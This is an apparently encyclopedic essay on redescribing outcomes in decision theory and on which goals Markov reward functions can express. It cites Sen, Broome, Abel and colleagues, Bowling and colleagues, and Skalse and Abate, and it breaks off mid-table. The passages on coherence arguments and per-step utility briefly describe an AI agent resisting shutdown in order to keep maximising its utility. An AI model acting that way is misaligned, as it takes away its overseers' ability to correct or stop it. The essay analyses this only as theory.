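In *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, a character called N argues that the obvious reason for an agent to get rid of path-dependent preferences is to avoid such losses. Another character, J, replies that competition eliminates systems that others can drain of resources, but puts no comparable pressure on systems to lose their path dependence. *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) calls the incomplete preferences of markets a loophole in the usual argument that anything inexploitable maximises a utility function.

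The coin toss shows that the committee would do better if it could choose before the toss. This does not mean the committee contradicts itself, since it makes the same choice whenever it is in the same full state. A chance to sign an agreement before the toss would be a new menu, and we cannot tell from the committee's vetoes after the toss what it would choose.

### What the state must include and what it must omit

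For the academic to count as a money pump, the description has to record her money and ignore her past trades.

| The state records | After three trades |
|---|---|
| the contract | she is back in her original state and has lost nothing |
| the contract and her money | she is in a state she likes less than the one she started in |
| the contract, her money and her past trades | she is in a new state, and her original preferences don't show that she would have made the last trade |

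The middle description is reasonable for many people, but it is an assumption that an observer can test. The observer gives the academic contract C and $8, tells her that there will be only one offer, and lets her pay $1 to swap C for A. On another occasion, the observer makes the same final offer after she has paid for two swaps and has C and $8 left. If she accepts only on the first occasion, her past trades are a hidden variable, and no preference relation on contracts and money can express her choices.

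## Descriptions so fine that every behaviour fits

If the academic's choices depend on her past trades, a preference relation can express them once the states include those trades. With enough detail in the states, every behaviour fits some preference relation, so an observer who knows only that an agent has preferences over such states can predict nothing about what it will do. One can prove this by adding the menu to each option, or by treating every complete history as a separate state.

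### Labelling each option with its menu

Take any choice rule that picks exactly one option from each menu, and write c(M) for the option it picks from M. Describe an option h on the menu M by the pair (h, M), so that the same option on two menus gives two different states. Now let

(c(M), M) ≻ (h, M) for every other option h in M

and let the relation contain nothing else. On each menu only the chosen option is unbeaten, so the relation expresses the choice rule. It also has no cycles. Every state in a cycle must beat one state and lose to another, but here nothing beats a chosen option and a refused option beats nothing.

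The academic took B over A, C over B and A over C. With the menus included, her choices become

(B, {A, B}) ≻ (A, {A, B})

(C, {B, C}) ≻ (B, {B, C})

(A, {A, C}) ≻ (C, {A, C})

These six states are all different, so the three preferences no longer join up into a circle.

Requiring a complete and transitive ranking would not rule out any behaviour. We can give every chosen pair a utility of 1 and every refused pair a utility of 0, which ranks all the pairs on two levels. This also covers an agent willing to take several options from one menu, since they can all have a utility of 1.

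Sen's contraction condition becomes trivial in the same way. Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, recall that when an agent picks one option from each menu, contraction is normally enough to ensure that the choices come from a ranking. But once the options are labelled, no menu of two or more options is contained in another, so no choice can violate the condition.

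The proof assumes that the agent always makes the same choice from the same menu. If it doesn't, the label must also include the occasion, as in the table of timestamps for the rock-paper-scissors program.

### A utility function on whole histories

The other proof concerns an agent that alternates between observing and acting for T steps. A complete history is then a sequence o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, …, o_T, a_T of observations and actions. A deterministic policy π is a rule that gives one action for every sequence of events the agent might have seen so far. For any such policy, define a utility function on complete histories:

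u(H) = 1 if aₜ = π(o₁, a₁, …, oₜ) at every step t

u(H) = 0 otherwise

An agent that follows π always produces a history with utility 1, whatever it observes, so its expected utility is 1, the highest possible. If another policy has probability p of departing from π at some point, its expected utility is 1 − p. So any policy that maximises expected utility acts exactly as π does in every situation it has a chance of reaching.

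Suppose an agent moves left or right, sees a coin land, and then moves again. Its policy is to go left first, then left again after heads or right after tails. Two of the eight possible histories, "left, heads, left" and "left, tails, right", have utility 1. Following the policy earns 1 however the coin lands, while always going left earns 1/2 on average if the coin is fair. The same construction also works for a policy of going right after heads.

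Shah used a variant in 2018 that gives the agent one point for each step on which it follows the policy. Unlike the all-or-nothing version, this still favours the policy after the agent has made a mistake. But it can favour departing from the policy if the agent's actions affect how long the process lasts. Suppose a machine's policy is to work for two steps and switch itself off on the third, but to work until step 10 if it is still running after that. Following the policy earns three points. If the machine stays on at step 3 and then follows the policy for the remaining seven steps, it earns nine. The all-or-nothing utility doesn't reward the machine for staying on.

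Both versions require the history to include everything the policy responds to, such as a program's stored number. A policy whose actions are random even given all of this maximises a utility that assigns 1 to every history the policy might produce, but a policy that takes the same actions with different probabilities maximises the same utility. Because expected utility is an average, no utility function on these histories can make one particular random policy the only best one.

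The proof also allows any function on histories to count as a utility function. To write down the one used in the proof, we must already know the policy. Someone who has seen an agent act 99 times can't use the construction to predict the hundredth action, because whatever the agent does next, some utility function fits all 100 actions.

### The polite guest

In practice, theorists add one detail because the original states seem to omit something the agent reasonably cares about, rather than refining the description until everything fits. Sen's polite guest, who would take an apple but not the last one, is an example. Sen's 1993 article also contains a version with cake, in which the guest takes the medium slice when offered small, medium and large slices, but takes the small one when offered only small and medium. This violates contraction, because removing the large slice has made the medium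 slice unacceptable.

We can remove the violation by including in each state what she leaves for the other person. "Medium for her, small for him" is a different state from "medium for her, small or large for him", so the two menus no longer have any state in common. But this makes contraction impossible to violate, so she would have satisfied it even if she had chosen on a whim.

Another redescription labels each slice by its rank in size, so the guest now takes the second-largest slice both times. Baccelli and Mongin hold that contraction is satisfied only vacuously under either redescription, because the menus can no longer be compared. This seems wrong for the rank labels. The menu {second-largest, largest} lies inside {smallest, second-largest, largest}, so contraction applies, and her choices satisfy it. A guest who took the medium slice both times would now violate it, since that slice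 is second-largest on one menu and largest on the other.

Ranking the slices by size, by contrast, merges some options as well as separating others. It treats the medium slice of three and the small slice of two as the same state, because each is the second-largest. Baccelli and Mongin observe that defenders of redescription seem never to have considered making outcomes coarser. Here, the merging makes the description testable, because it lets us predict that she will take the second-largest of four slices. But preferences over the new states can't express a concern with actual size, such as a willingness to take the largest slice when all of them are tiny.

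Sen's other visitor would stay for tea but leaves when the host offers a choice of tea or cocaine. The economist Walter Bossert describes each option by the set of outcomes it might lead to. Before the host mentions cocaine, staying for tea could mean tea in an ordinary house or tea in a house where people take cocaine. Afterwards, only the second is possible. The visitor can rank the uncertain option above leaving, and leaving above tea in a house where people take cocaine. Baccelli and Mongin point out that this connects the example to a general theory of choice under uncertainty, but contraction still holds only because the smaller menu no longer lies inside the larger one.

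### The mother's coin

In an example that Mark Machina published in 1989, following an earlier one by Peter Diamond, a mother has two children, Abigail and Benjamin, and a treat that she can't divide. She is indifferent between giving it to Abigail and giving it to Benjamin, but she would rather toss a coin than do either.

If the outcomes record only who gets the treat, this violates expected utility theory, under which a mixture is never worth more than the better of its parts. Paying for a coin flip between two lotteries violates the theory for the same reason.

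The usual redescription distinguishes "Abigail gets the treat by a fair toss" from "Abigail gets the treat because her mother chose her", and does the same for Benjamin. If the outcomes reached by a toss have utility 1 and the others 0, tossing the coin is best. The new outcomes also explain why the mother doesn't toss again. Suppose Abigail wins, and Benjamin argues that since their mother prefers a toss to giving Abigail the treat, she should toss again. His argument works on the original description, and whoever loses the next toss can repeat it. On the new description, Abigail has already won the treat by a fair toss, so another toss would be no improvement.

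But von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory requires preferences over all lotteries on the outcomes. One such lottery gives "Abigail gets it by a fair toss" with certainty, which is impossible, because a toss that Abigail is certain to win isn't fair. The theory now requires the mother to rank options that nobody could offer her. The redescription would also make the theory fit a mother who insists on a coin that favours Abigail by 70 to 30 because she thinks 70 is lucky.

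Machina argued that someone can reasonably take account of the chances already run when deciding what to do next, even if her preferences don't fit the expected utility formula. He didn't use the example to defend expected utility.

### The traveller who stays at home

The philosopher John Broome describes a man called Maurice whose preferences about holidays form a cycle. Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because sightseeing bores him. He prefers Rome to climbing in the mountains, because climbing frightens him. And he prefers climbing to staying at home, because he thinks it would be cowardly to stay at home when he could go climbing.

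The cycle disappears if turning down Rome and turning down the mountains lead to different states:

(home, refusing Rome) ≻ Rome ≻ mountains ≻ (home, refusing the mountains)

Transitivity then requires Maurice to prefer one version of staying at home to the other, but nobody can offer him that choice. If someone offers him only Rome, staying at home means refusing Rome. If someone offers him both trips, it means refusing both, which is a third state. On the mental reading, he may still have the preference, since he would feel ashamed in one case and not in the other, but on the behavioural reading it corresponds to no possible choice.

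We can't predict from the new ranking what he would do if he could choose either trip or stay at home, because the ranking omits the state in which he refuses both trips. All his choices so far are consistent with placing that state at the top, if he thinks refusing Rome gives him a respectable excuse, or at the bottom, if he doesn't.

### Rules for telling outcomes apart

The statistician Howard Raiffa saw this danger in 1968. He complained that if theorists could distinguish receiving nothing with regret from receiving nothing without it, then "no longer is zero the same as zero". Several philosophers have since looked for rules about when two outcomes may count as different. Baccelli and Mongin discuss three such rules, following Lara Buchak's classification.

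| Proposed by | Two outcomes are different if and only if | What we need to know about Maurice |
|---|---|---|
| John Broome | they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one of them | whether it is rational to mind having refused the mountains |
| James Dreier | the agent actually prefers one of them | whether Maurice minds |
| Philip Pettit | they differ in properties the agent desires or wants to avoid | whether Maurice wants to avoid cowardice |

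Under Broome's rule, if it is rational to mind being cowardly, Maurice's preferences can be transitive. If it isn't, his two versions of staying at home are the same outcome, and his preferences are cyclic and irrational. The rule would also block the general proof by labelling, because the mere fact that an option appeared on one menu and not another gives no reason to care.

Baccelli and Mongin think "rational" is ambiguous here. In a thin sense, the cake-eater's preference is rational if her choices are consistent once we assume she wants to be polite. In a thick sense, we would also have to ask whether politeness was appropriate at that table, and perhaps what justifies politeness as a custom. They think the thin sense is the one relevant to contraction.

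Dreier objects that a reason that would justify a pattern of choices may not be the agent's own reason. Someone might make the same cyclic choices as Maurice because he had forgotten what he chose before. Cowardice could explain the pattern, but if he never thought about cowardice, his choices would really be inconsistent.

His own rule avoids this because it depends on what the agent in fact prefers, but an observer then has to find that out. Dreier suggests asking the agent. That may work for a polite guest, but it is less likely to work for someone choosing between complicated gambles, who may not recognise the distinctions a theorist has drawn. On the behavioural reading, there is no preference to find out between Maurice's two versions of home, because no menu can contain both.

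Pettit's rule is based on the properties behind a preference, but Baccelli and Mongin doubt that it gives different results from Dreier's. If Maurice wants to avoid cowardice, that is presumably why he prefers one version of home to the other. Of the three rules, they favour Dreier's, and they would use Broome's only where asking the agent is impractical or unnecessary. Asking is unnecessary for the visitor who leaves the house with cocaine, since his reason is obvious.

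### Whether redescription saves the axioms

A rule for telling outcomes apart doesn't guarantee that a redescription explains anything. Baccelli and Mongin therefore propose a further test: develop the redescription into a full theory and check whether it satisfies the axiom while still allowing the puzzling choices. They apply this test to gambles that the economist Maurice Allais devised in 1953. One version of the gambles uses an urn of 100 numbered balls, with prizes in millions of old French francs.

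| | Balls 1–10 | Ball 11 | Balls 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice: safe option | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| First choice: risky option | 500 | 0 | 100 |
| Second choice: safer option | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Second choice: riskier option | 500 | 0 | 0 |

Allais thought it reasonable to take the safe option in the first choice and the riskier one in the second. This violates Savage's sure-thing principle that balls paying the same under both options should not affect the choice. Ignoring balls 12 to 100 makes the two choices identical.

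A common redescription appeals to regret. Someone who gambles in the first choice and draws ball 11 has given up a certain fortune, so her outcome is "0 with regret". In the second choice she would probably have won nothing anyway, so her outcome is "0 without regret". The zeros are now different outcomes, so the sure-thing principle no longer applies.

This leaves out the regret of someone who plays safe, draws one of balls 1 to 10, and misses the 500 million. Suppose she wants to minimise her largest possible regret. In the first choice, the safe option's largest regret is u(500) − u(100), and the risky option's is u(100) − u(0). The figures are the same in the second choice. So unless the two regrets are equal, she will play safe both times or take the risk both times. Baccelli and Mongin find that more sophisticated theories of regret don't produce Allais's choices either, unless they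 treat the gambles as separate draws.

Disappointment, unlike regret, depends on what the same gamble might have paid. The risky option pays 139 million on average in the first choice but only 50 million in the second, so winning nothing is more disappointing in the first. A theory of disappointment can reproduce Allais's choices, but it violates the sure-thing principle. So neither a full theory of regret nor one of disappointment can both reproduce the choices and satisfy the principle.

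The redescription that does best in their comparison concerns a puzzle by Daniel Ellsberg. An urn contains one red ball and two others, each of which may be black or yellow. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". To explain this, theorists have separated uncertainty about what is in the urn from uncertainty about which ball will come out. Expected utility theory then applies to each kind of uncertainty on its own, but not to both together. This redescribes what the agent is uncertain about, but not the outcomes.

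### Values in a formal theory

Many decision theorists regard their subject as a theory of means. Thoma (2017), in *Advice for the Steady*, traces this to a view usually associated with David Hume, that people should choose the best means to their ends but rationality places no requirements on the ends themselves. On a moderate version, preferences should also fit together, for instance by being transitive.

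Broome argued that even the moderate version is unstable. If theorists may redescribe outcomes freely, transitivity rules nothing out. If they use his rule to limit redescription, they must decide what it is rational to care about before they can tell whether someone's preferences are transitive, which means judging people's ends after all.

*Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* (2017) answers that decision theory assumes the description of a problem captures everything relevant to the agent, and does not assess whether that description is legitimate. On this view, Maurice's preferences are consistent under one description and inconsistent under the other, and choosing between the descriptions is a task for a separate theory of representation, which nobody has yet worked out. This protects the formal theory, but without a theory of representation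 we still can't tell whether Maurice himself is irrational.

Thoma argues instead that we should judge actions by the agent's more basic desires, not by preferences over fully specified outcomes. In one of her examples, someone has cyclic preferences among three apartments that differ in size, view and length of commute, and a money pump returns her to the first apartment with $25 less. Her preferences over complete outcomes can't explain what went wrong, because although she prefers the first apartment without the loss to what she has now, she also prefers one of the others to that, and so on around the cycle. Her more basic desires do explain it, since she wants money and gave some up without getting more space, a better view or a shorter commute in return.

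This suggests a limit on redescription that doesn't require judging what she ought to want. A model could distinguish outcomes only by the features she has desires about. But the formal theory also becomes weaker. Thoma concludes that rationality in this sense requires people to have preferences without cycles only if they want their dispositions to choose to stay stable over time and across situations. Others could avoid losing money by occasionally choosing against their preferences, or by changing them for a while.

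The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz suggests restricting the utility function instead, while keeping the simple rule of maximising expected utility and describing outcomes in as much detail as necessary. A theory of regret could then specify how much a regretted loss lowers utility, rather than only allowing it to count as a different outcome. Mongin and Baccelli have called this approach impractical for regret, and Schwarz accepts that they may be right.

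### What the result means for coherent agents

The proof about whole histories became important in a debate over whether advanced artificial agents will pursue goals. *There are no coherence theorems* summarises and disputes one argument in this debate. The argument starts from the claim that an agent is liable to follow a strategy that is worse by its own standards than another available one, unless the agent can be represented as maximising expected utility. Advanced agents would presumably avoid such strategies, so the conclusion is that we should expect them to maximise expected utility. Some people further inferred that these agents would pursue goals in the outside world.

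Shah objected that the further inference doesn't follow. Any deterministic policy maximises the utility function built from it, including that of a robot that only twitches or an agent that always takes the action whose name begins with A. Neither needs goals in the ordinary sense, and there is no obvious way to exploit either. Shah didn't claim that advanced systems will lack goals. People may well build systems that have them, but an argument for this has to draw on facts about people and how they build machines.

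Richard Ngo's *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) discusses an agent that pays $50 for each leg of a journey from San Francisco to San Jose, on to Berkeley and back to San Francisco. As with the money pump, this behaviour can be consistent if the agent's preferences are over complete courses of events. We can call it incoherent only if we assume that the agent's preferences are over how the world is at a given moment, and that it could have stayed where it was.

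Ngo finds no theorem that requires preferences of the second kind, and some sensible goals don't fit them. Someone may want to write a book that at least one person reads every year for the next thousand years. There may never be a moment when the world contains enough evidence to show whether this has happened, since the records may be lost or forged. Another of Ngo's examples, suggested by Shah, is a musician who wants to play a whole song and would not be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely believing she had played the rest.

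The agent also never returns to exactly the same condition. By the time it is back in San Francisco, it is older, has new memories, and may have sunburn. If the states include all this, the agent never faces the same choice twice, and preferences over momentary conditions rule out no more behaviour than preferences over histories. We normally ignore such differences, so someone who refuses an ice cream and accepts the same offer a second later seems inconsistent, even though she now remembers refusing. But the formal theory allows an agent to care a great deal about that memory.

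Ngo concludes that coherence has content only relative to the features people consider important, and proposes dropping it as a formal way to predict behaviour. In a note he later added at the top of the essay, he says he is no longer confident that his two definitions are useful, but he stands by the broad argument.

### Simple utility functions still rule things out

The usual answer to both is that nobody expects an agent to have a utility function written specially to match its behaviour. If we allow only simple functions, most behaviour no longer fits. An agent with two possible actions in each of 100 situations has 2¹⁰⁰ deterministic policies. Fewer than 2⁸⁰ descriptions are shorter than 80 bits. If each of these descriptions specifies a utility function with a single best policy, they account for less than one policy in a million.

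A simple function can also be wrong. Suppose we describe the twitching robot as maximising the number of times it twitches. A capable agent with that aim would try to stop anyone from switching it off, so that it could keep twitching. If the robot is just a random number generator connected to some motors, it won't resist, and the description will have predicted its behaviour incorrectly. The function built from the robot's policy gives the correct prediction, but only because whoever wrote it already knew what the robot would do.

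Shah accepts part of this answer. If an agent contained an explicit utility function and acted to maximise it, he would usually expect it to have goals, because a function that fits inside an agent has to be fairly simple. But simplicity alone doesn't produce goals. "Take the action whose name begins with A" is a short rule, and a utility function that rewards obeying it is nearly as short.

The remaining argument for expecting agents to have goals depends on what shapes those agents. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues that there is pressure towards goal-directed behaviour, which can come from the agents themselves, from the people who make them and from competition. For example, a delivery robot that keeps driving round the same three streets may be maximising a utility function on histories that favours going in circles. The firm that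 sells it will still redesign it, because customers pay for parcels to arrive.

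## Rewards that depend only on the current state

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. Engineers usually express its goal, such as delivering parcels, as a reward function, which gives a number for each state and action. The agent then learns to collect as high a total as it can. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" is that we can think of all goals as maximising the expected total of some such number. Whether that is true depends partly on what the states include.

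### Adding up the steps

If the agent takes action a₀ in state s₀, then a₁ in s₁, and so on, its total is

R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …

Here R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s. The discount factor γ usually lies between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. When chance is involved, the agent maximises the expected total. Researchers call R a Markov reward function because the reward for the current step does not depend on what happened earlier.

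A ranking can put histories in any order, whereas a reward function determines the value of every history from the same few numbers. For example, with two states and two actions, there are more than a million possible sequences of ten state–action pairs, and four rewards determine the value of each one.

### Two rooms and two buttons

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example, with two states and two actions, of a goal that no such function can express. A robot starts in the left of two rooms. In each room it presses button 1 or button 2, and either button moves it to the other room. A policy here chooses one button for each room, so there are four policies. The robot's task is to press different buttons in the two rooms, and it doesn't matter which button goes with which room.

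Let x₁ and x₂ be the rewards for the two buttons in the left room, and y₁ and y₂ the rewards in the right room. The robot is in the left room at steps 0, 2, 4 and so on, and in the right room at steps 1, 3, 5 and so on. If it presses button i on the left and button j on the right, its total is therefore

V(i, j) = (xᵢ + γyⱼ) / (1 − γ²)

Each acceptable policy has to score higher than each unacceptable one:

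V(1, 2) > V(1, 1)

V(1, 2) > V(2, 2)

V(2, 1) > V(1, 1)

V(2, 1) > V(2, 2)

Adding the four inequalities gives

2V(1, 2) + 2V(2, 1) > 2V(1, 1) + 2V(2, 2)

But each side equals 2(x₁ + x₂ + γy₁ + γy₂) / (1 − γ²), so the inequality is impossible. This happens because the robot earns the same reward for pressing button 2 in the right room whichever button it pressed in the left room.

A ranking of the four policies can put the two acceptable ones on top. There are 75 ways to rank four policies, counting ties. With a reward function, the ranking depends only on the signs of four quantities: d = x₁ − x₂, e = γ(y₁ − y₂), d + e and d − e. These signs can combine in 17 ways, so a reward function can produce only 17 of the 75 rankings.

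Abel and colleagues show that changing the discount factor or the way the robot moves between rooms wouldn't help. In another of their examples, an agent on a grid should always move in the same direction, but it can be any direction. If the state is just the agent's position, no Markov reward function makes the four policies that do this better than all others.

### How far the theorem reaches

Abel and colleagues consider three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies, and an ordering of trajectories of a fixed length. They prove that for each kind, some environment has a task that no Markov reward function can express. The two-room example proves this for all three kinds.

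*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) informally restates the result as a stronger claim, that every finite environment has a set of acceptable policies that no Markov reward function can express. This is false for an environment with a single state, where a policy is just a choice of action, because a reward of 1 for each acceptable action and 0 for the others expresses any set of acceptable policies.

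The stronger version does hold if there are at least two states and two actions. Suppose only two policies are acceptable, and they take different actions in exactly two states. Then some unacceptable policy does at least as well as one of them, whatever the rewards. If one of the two earns less than the maximum, changing its action in some single state produces a policy that does at least as well. This new policy is unacceptable because it differs from the old one in only one state. If both earn the maximum but one never visits one of the two states, changing its action there doesn't affect its total. If both earn the maximum and visit both states, both policies' actions are optimal in each state, so a policy that copies one of them in the first state and the other in the second also earns the maximum.

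Abel and Ho compare goals to a language in which rewards are the syntax and the policy rankings they produce are the meaning. Doubling every reward leaves the ranking unchanged, so the original and doubled reward functions have the same meaning. The ranking needed for the two-room task is a meaning that rewards depending only on the current state cannot express.

### How often random tasks are expressible

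Abel and colleagues tested whether such tasks are rare, using an algorithm that finds a suitable reward function whenever one exists. For each policy, the algorithm computes the expected number of times that the agent takes each action in each state, giving later times less weight. The policy's total reward is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by the corresponding reward, so each requirement that one policy beat another is a linear inequality in the rewards. Linear programming, a standard method, then either solves the inequalities or shows that they have no solution.

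Under the group's stricter standard, a reward function expresses a set of acceptable policies if they all tie for the highest total reward. Under the looser standard, each acceptable policy only has to earn more than every unacceptable one. The two-room example has 15 possible non-empty sets of acceptable policies. A reward function can express 13 of them under the looser standard and nine under the stricter one. Those nine are all four sets with one policy, four of the six pairs, none of the four triples, and the set of all four policies.

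Abel and colleagues ran their experiments in small environments with random transitions. By default, each environment had four states and three actions, which makes 81 policies, and the discount factor was 0.95. They drew 200 random tasks for each data point. In nearly all cases, some tasks were inexpressible. Many tasks also failed the stricter standard but met the looser one. The expressible share fell as the number of acceptable policies grew and as those policies became less alike. They warn that these trends may not hold in other environments.

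If the agent can reach every state whatever it does, a reward function can single out a pair of policies only when they choose different actions in exactly one state. Each of the 81 policies differs in this way from eight of the other 80, so exactly one pair in ten is expressible.

### Temporal indifference

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, asked exactly which preferences a Markov reward function can express. They begin with preferences over probability distributions on finite histories. Write A ≿ B if distribution A is at least as good as B, and pA + (1 − p)C for a mixture that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. Four of their axioms come from von Neumann and Morgenstern. Preferences must be complete and transitive, including across ties, and they must meet two conditions on mixtures:

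- Independence: A ≿ B if and only if pA + (1 − p)C ≿ pB + (1 − p)C, for every C and every p strictly between 0 and 1.
- Continuity: if A ≿ B ≿ C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

These four hold if and only if the agent maximises the expected value of some utility function u on histories. To get from utilities to Markov rewards, Bowling and colleagues add an axiom that they call temporal γ-indifference. Let t be a single step, such as pressing button 1 in the left room, and let t·A mean that t happens first and is followed by a history drawn from A. The axiom requires, for some number γ(t) between 0 and 1 that may depend on the step, that

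[1/(1 + γ(t))] (t·A) + [γ(t)/(1 + γ(t))] B ~ [1/(1 + γ(t))] (t·B) + [γ(t)/(1 + γ(t))] A

In terms of utility, this says

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) [u(A) − u(B)]

An extra step at the beginning may shrink the difference between two futures but can't reverse it. Suppose γ(t) is 1 and a coin decides which of two histories the agent gets, with the step t added in front of one of them. The axiom then requires that the agent not care which history has the extra step, even if it likes one history much more than the other.

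With all five axioms, and only then, there is a reward r(t) for each step such that

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

To find this reward, let B be the empty history, with utility 0. The axiom then becomes u(t·A) = u(t) + γ(t)u(A), so r(t) is the utility of t on its own. Conversely, if rewards of this form exist, subtracting the equation for t·B from the equation for t·A gives the axiom.

The two-room task violates the axiom. Let A be "button 2 in the right room" and B be "button 1 in the right room". After button 1 in the left room, A must be better than B, so u(A) > u(B). After button 2 in the left room, B must be better than A, so u(B) > u(A), which contradicts the first requirement. Bowling and colleagues mention only the case of button 1, which is consistent with the axiom on its own.

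This result gives precise conditions for the reward hypothesis, but it doesn't show that goals in general meet them. Someone could reasonably want the robot to press different buttons. That preference depends on an earlier action, which a reward for the current step can't take into account.

### Giving the reward a memory

Without temporal indifference, rewards can still express any utility function on finite histories if they are allowed to depend on the history. As Bowling and colleagues point out, one can let the reward for step t after history h be the change in utility that it brings about:

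r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

When these rewards are added up, each intermediate utility appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. What remains is the utility of the whole history minus that of the empty one. (If a fixed discount factor applies, the reward at step n has to be divided by γⁿ to cancel it.)

The drawback is that computing such a reward may require a complete record of the past, though often much less is enough. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) mentions the reward machines of Rodrigo Toro Icarte and co-workers. A reward machine is a finite automaton, which has a fixed number of internal states and moves between them according to what has just happened. The reward depends partly on the machine's current internal state.

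For the two rooms, the automaton only has to remember the last button:

| Last button | Button now | Reward | New memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| none | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

With a discount factor of 0.9, both acceptable policies earn 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9, while pressing the same button in both rooms earns 0.

If the state consists of the room and the automaton's memory, the reward is Markov again. There are five such states: the left room at the start, and each room with 1 or 2 as the last button. Policies can now depend on the last button, but this doesn't introduce any unwanted behaviour. The robot earns the maximum reward only if it changes button at every step. It also changes rooms at every step, so it then does exactly what one of the two acceptable policies would do. As with the record of past positions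 in chess, the memory has to include only what can still affect the reward.

*On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) solves the two-room problem by keeping the states unchanged and using two rewards. Pressing button 2 earns 1 of the first reward and −1 of the second, and pressing button 1 earns 0 of both. A policy is acceptable if its discounted total is at least 2 for the first reward and at least −8 for the second, which means the discounted number of times it presses button 2 must be between 2 and 8.

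| Policy | Discounted presses of button 2 | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| button 1 in both rooms | 0 | no |
| 1 on the left, 2 on the right | 4.74 | yes |
| 2 on the left, 1 on the right | 5.26 | yes |
| button 2 in both rooms | 10 | no |

Miura proves that several rewards with thresholds can pick out any set of deterministic policies, as long as no acceptable policy visits states and takes actions exactly as often as an unacceptable one. The proof doesn't extend to policies that choose at random. A robot that presses a random button every time has an expected count of 5, so it meets both thresholds, even though it repeats its previous press half the time. Different thresholds wouldn't help, because the random robot's expected count for each button in each room is the average of the counts for the two acceptable policies. The reward machine distinguishes the random robot from those two policies,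 since it gives the random robot only 4.5 on average.

### Risk

Skalse and Abate study three kinds of task that people often want to give agents. They count a reward function as expressing a task only if it ranks all policies correctly, because training in complex environments rarely finds the best policy.

One kind of preference involves risk. Someone may prefer a policy that reliably earns 5 to one that earns 11 or nothing with equal probability, even though the second earns 5.5 on average. Economists usually represent this with a utility function that rises more slowly as the total grows. If utility is the square root of the total, the reliable policy has an expected utility of 2.24 and the risky one 1.66.

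Skalse and Abate prove that one generally can't change a Markov reward function's attitude to risk without changing how it ranks trajectories. If two reward functions rank all infinite trajectories in the same order, and the discount factor is at least 0.5, then a trajectory's total discounted reward under one function is its total under the other multiplied by a positive constant, plus another constant. The two functions therefore have the same attitude to risk.

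Suppose an agent has only one state, may find a coin at each of two steps, and does not discount rewards. If it values coins by the square root of their number, one coin is worth 1 and two are worth about 1.41. But the state is the same at both steps, so if finding one coin gives a reward of 1, finding two gives 2. If the state also includes the number of coins found so far, the reward can be 1 for the first coin and about 0.41 for the second, which add up to the right total.

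Skalse and Abate note an exception. In a tree-shaped environment, paths branch but never rejoin, so the current state reveals how the agent got there, and a reward function can express any transformation of the totals. They don't consider this a practical solution, because whoever writes the reward function has to know the environment in detail, and the function may produce different behaviour in other environments.

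### What the agent could have done

Another kind of task, which Skalse and Abate call modal, concerns what is possible. Their example is the instruction that an agent always be able to return to where it started. The agent doesn't have to go back, so a record of where it went doesn't show whether it obeyed.

Suppose two buildings have the same rooms, but in one of them the cellar door locks behind anyone who goes in. A penalty for entering the cellar is right for that building and wrong for the other. More generally, Skalse and Abate prove that for any single environment, some ordinary reward function ranks the policies as the modal task does, but that no single function does so in every environment unless the task depends on the environment only trivially.

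The state here doesn't include whether the door locks. Adding earlier steps to the state doesn't help, since the robot may have taken the same steps in both buildings. If the state includes a map that shows which doors lock, a single reward function works in both buildings, but somebody has to supply the map. Skalse and Abate object that the point of reinforcement learning is to specify tasks for environments that nobody has mapped.

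### Several objectives

In the third kind of task, the agent has several rewards and some rule for combining them. Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward function can reproduce the resulting ranking only if a weighted sum of the separate rewards does. The result resembles a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which derives a group's preferences as a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

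Ranking policies by their lowest expected total, for example, cannot be done with a weighted sum of those totals. Suppose a robot takes one parcel a day to either of two villages for ten days, and its owner scores each policy by the expected number of parcels for the village that gets fewer in expectation. Always going to the northern village scores 0, because the southern one gets nothing, and always going south also scores 0. If the robot instead tosses a coin on the first day to choose one village for all ten days, the expected number is five for each village, so this policy scores 5. Under any weighted sum, the coin toss would score the average of the two simple policies, so it could not score higher than both.

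Skalse and Abate's intuitive explanation for the failure is that the best choice may depend on how much of each reward the agent has already received. Adding the two parcel counts to the state would provide this information, but whether that helps depends on what the owner wants. If she cares about the number of parcels that the worse-off village actually receives, the coin toss scores 0, alternating scores 5, and a reward function that uses the two counts can express her preference. If she cares about the expected numbers, as in the rule that Skalse and Abate analyse, the counts don't help because they record where the parcels went but not how likely they were to go elsewhere.

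### What finer states cannot repair

A reward function ranks options by adding rewards over time and averaging the totals, weighted by probability. Adding over time limits which preferences rewards can express only if the states leave out something that matters. For histories of limited length, rewards can reproduce any utility function if the states are detailed enough, because each reward can equal the change in utility at that step. Averaging requires preferences to satisfy independence and continuity, however detailed the states are.

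Goals with a limit on some expected quantity break this requirement, as Bowling and colleagues show. Suppose a robot should deliver as many parcels as possible while breaking no more than one on average, and any policy within the limit is better than any policy that exceeds it. The robot has three options:

| Option | Parcels delivered | Expected breakages |
|---|---|---|
| careful | 4 | 1 |
| fast | 10 | 2 |
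| idle | 0 | 0 |

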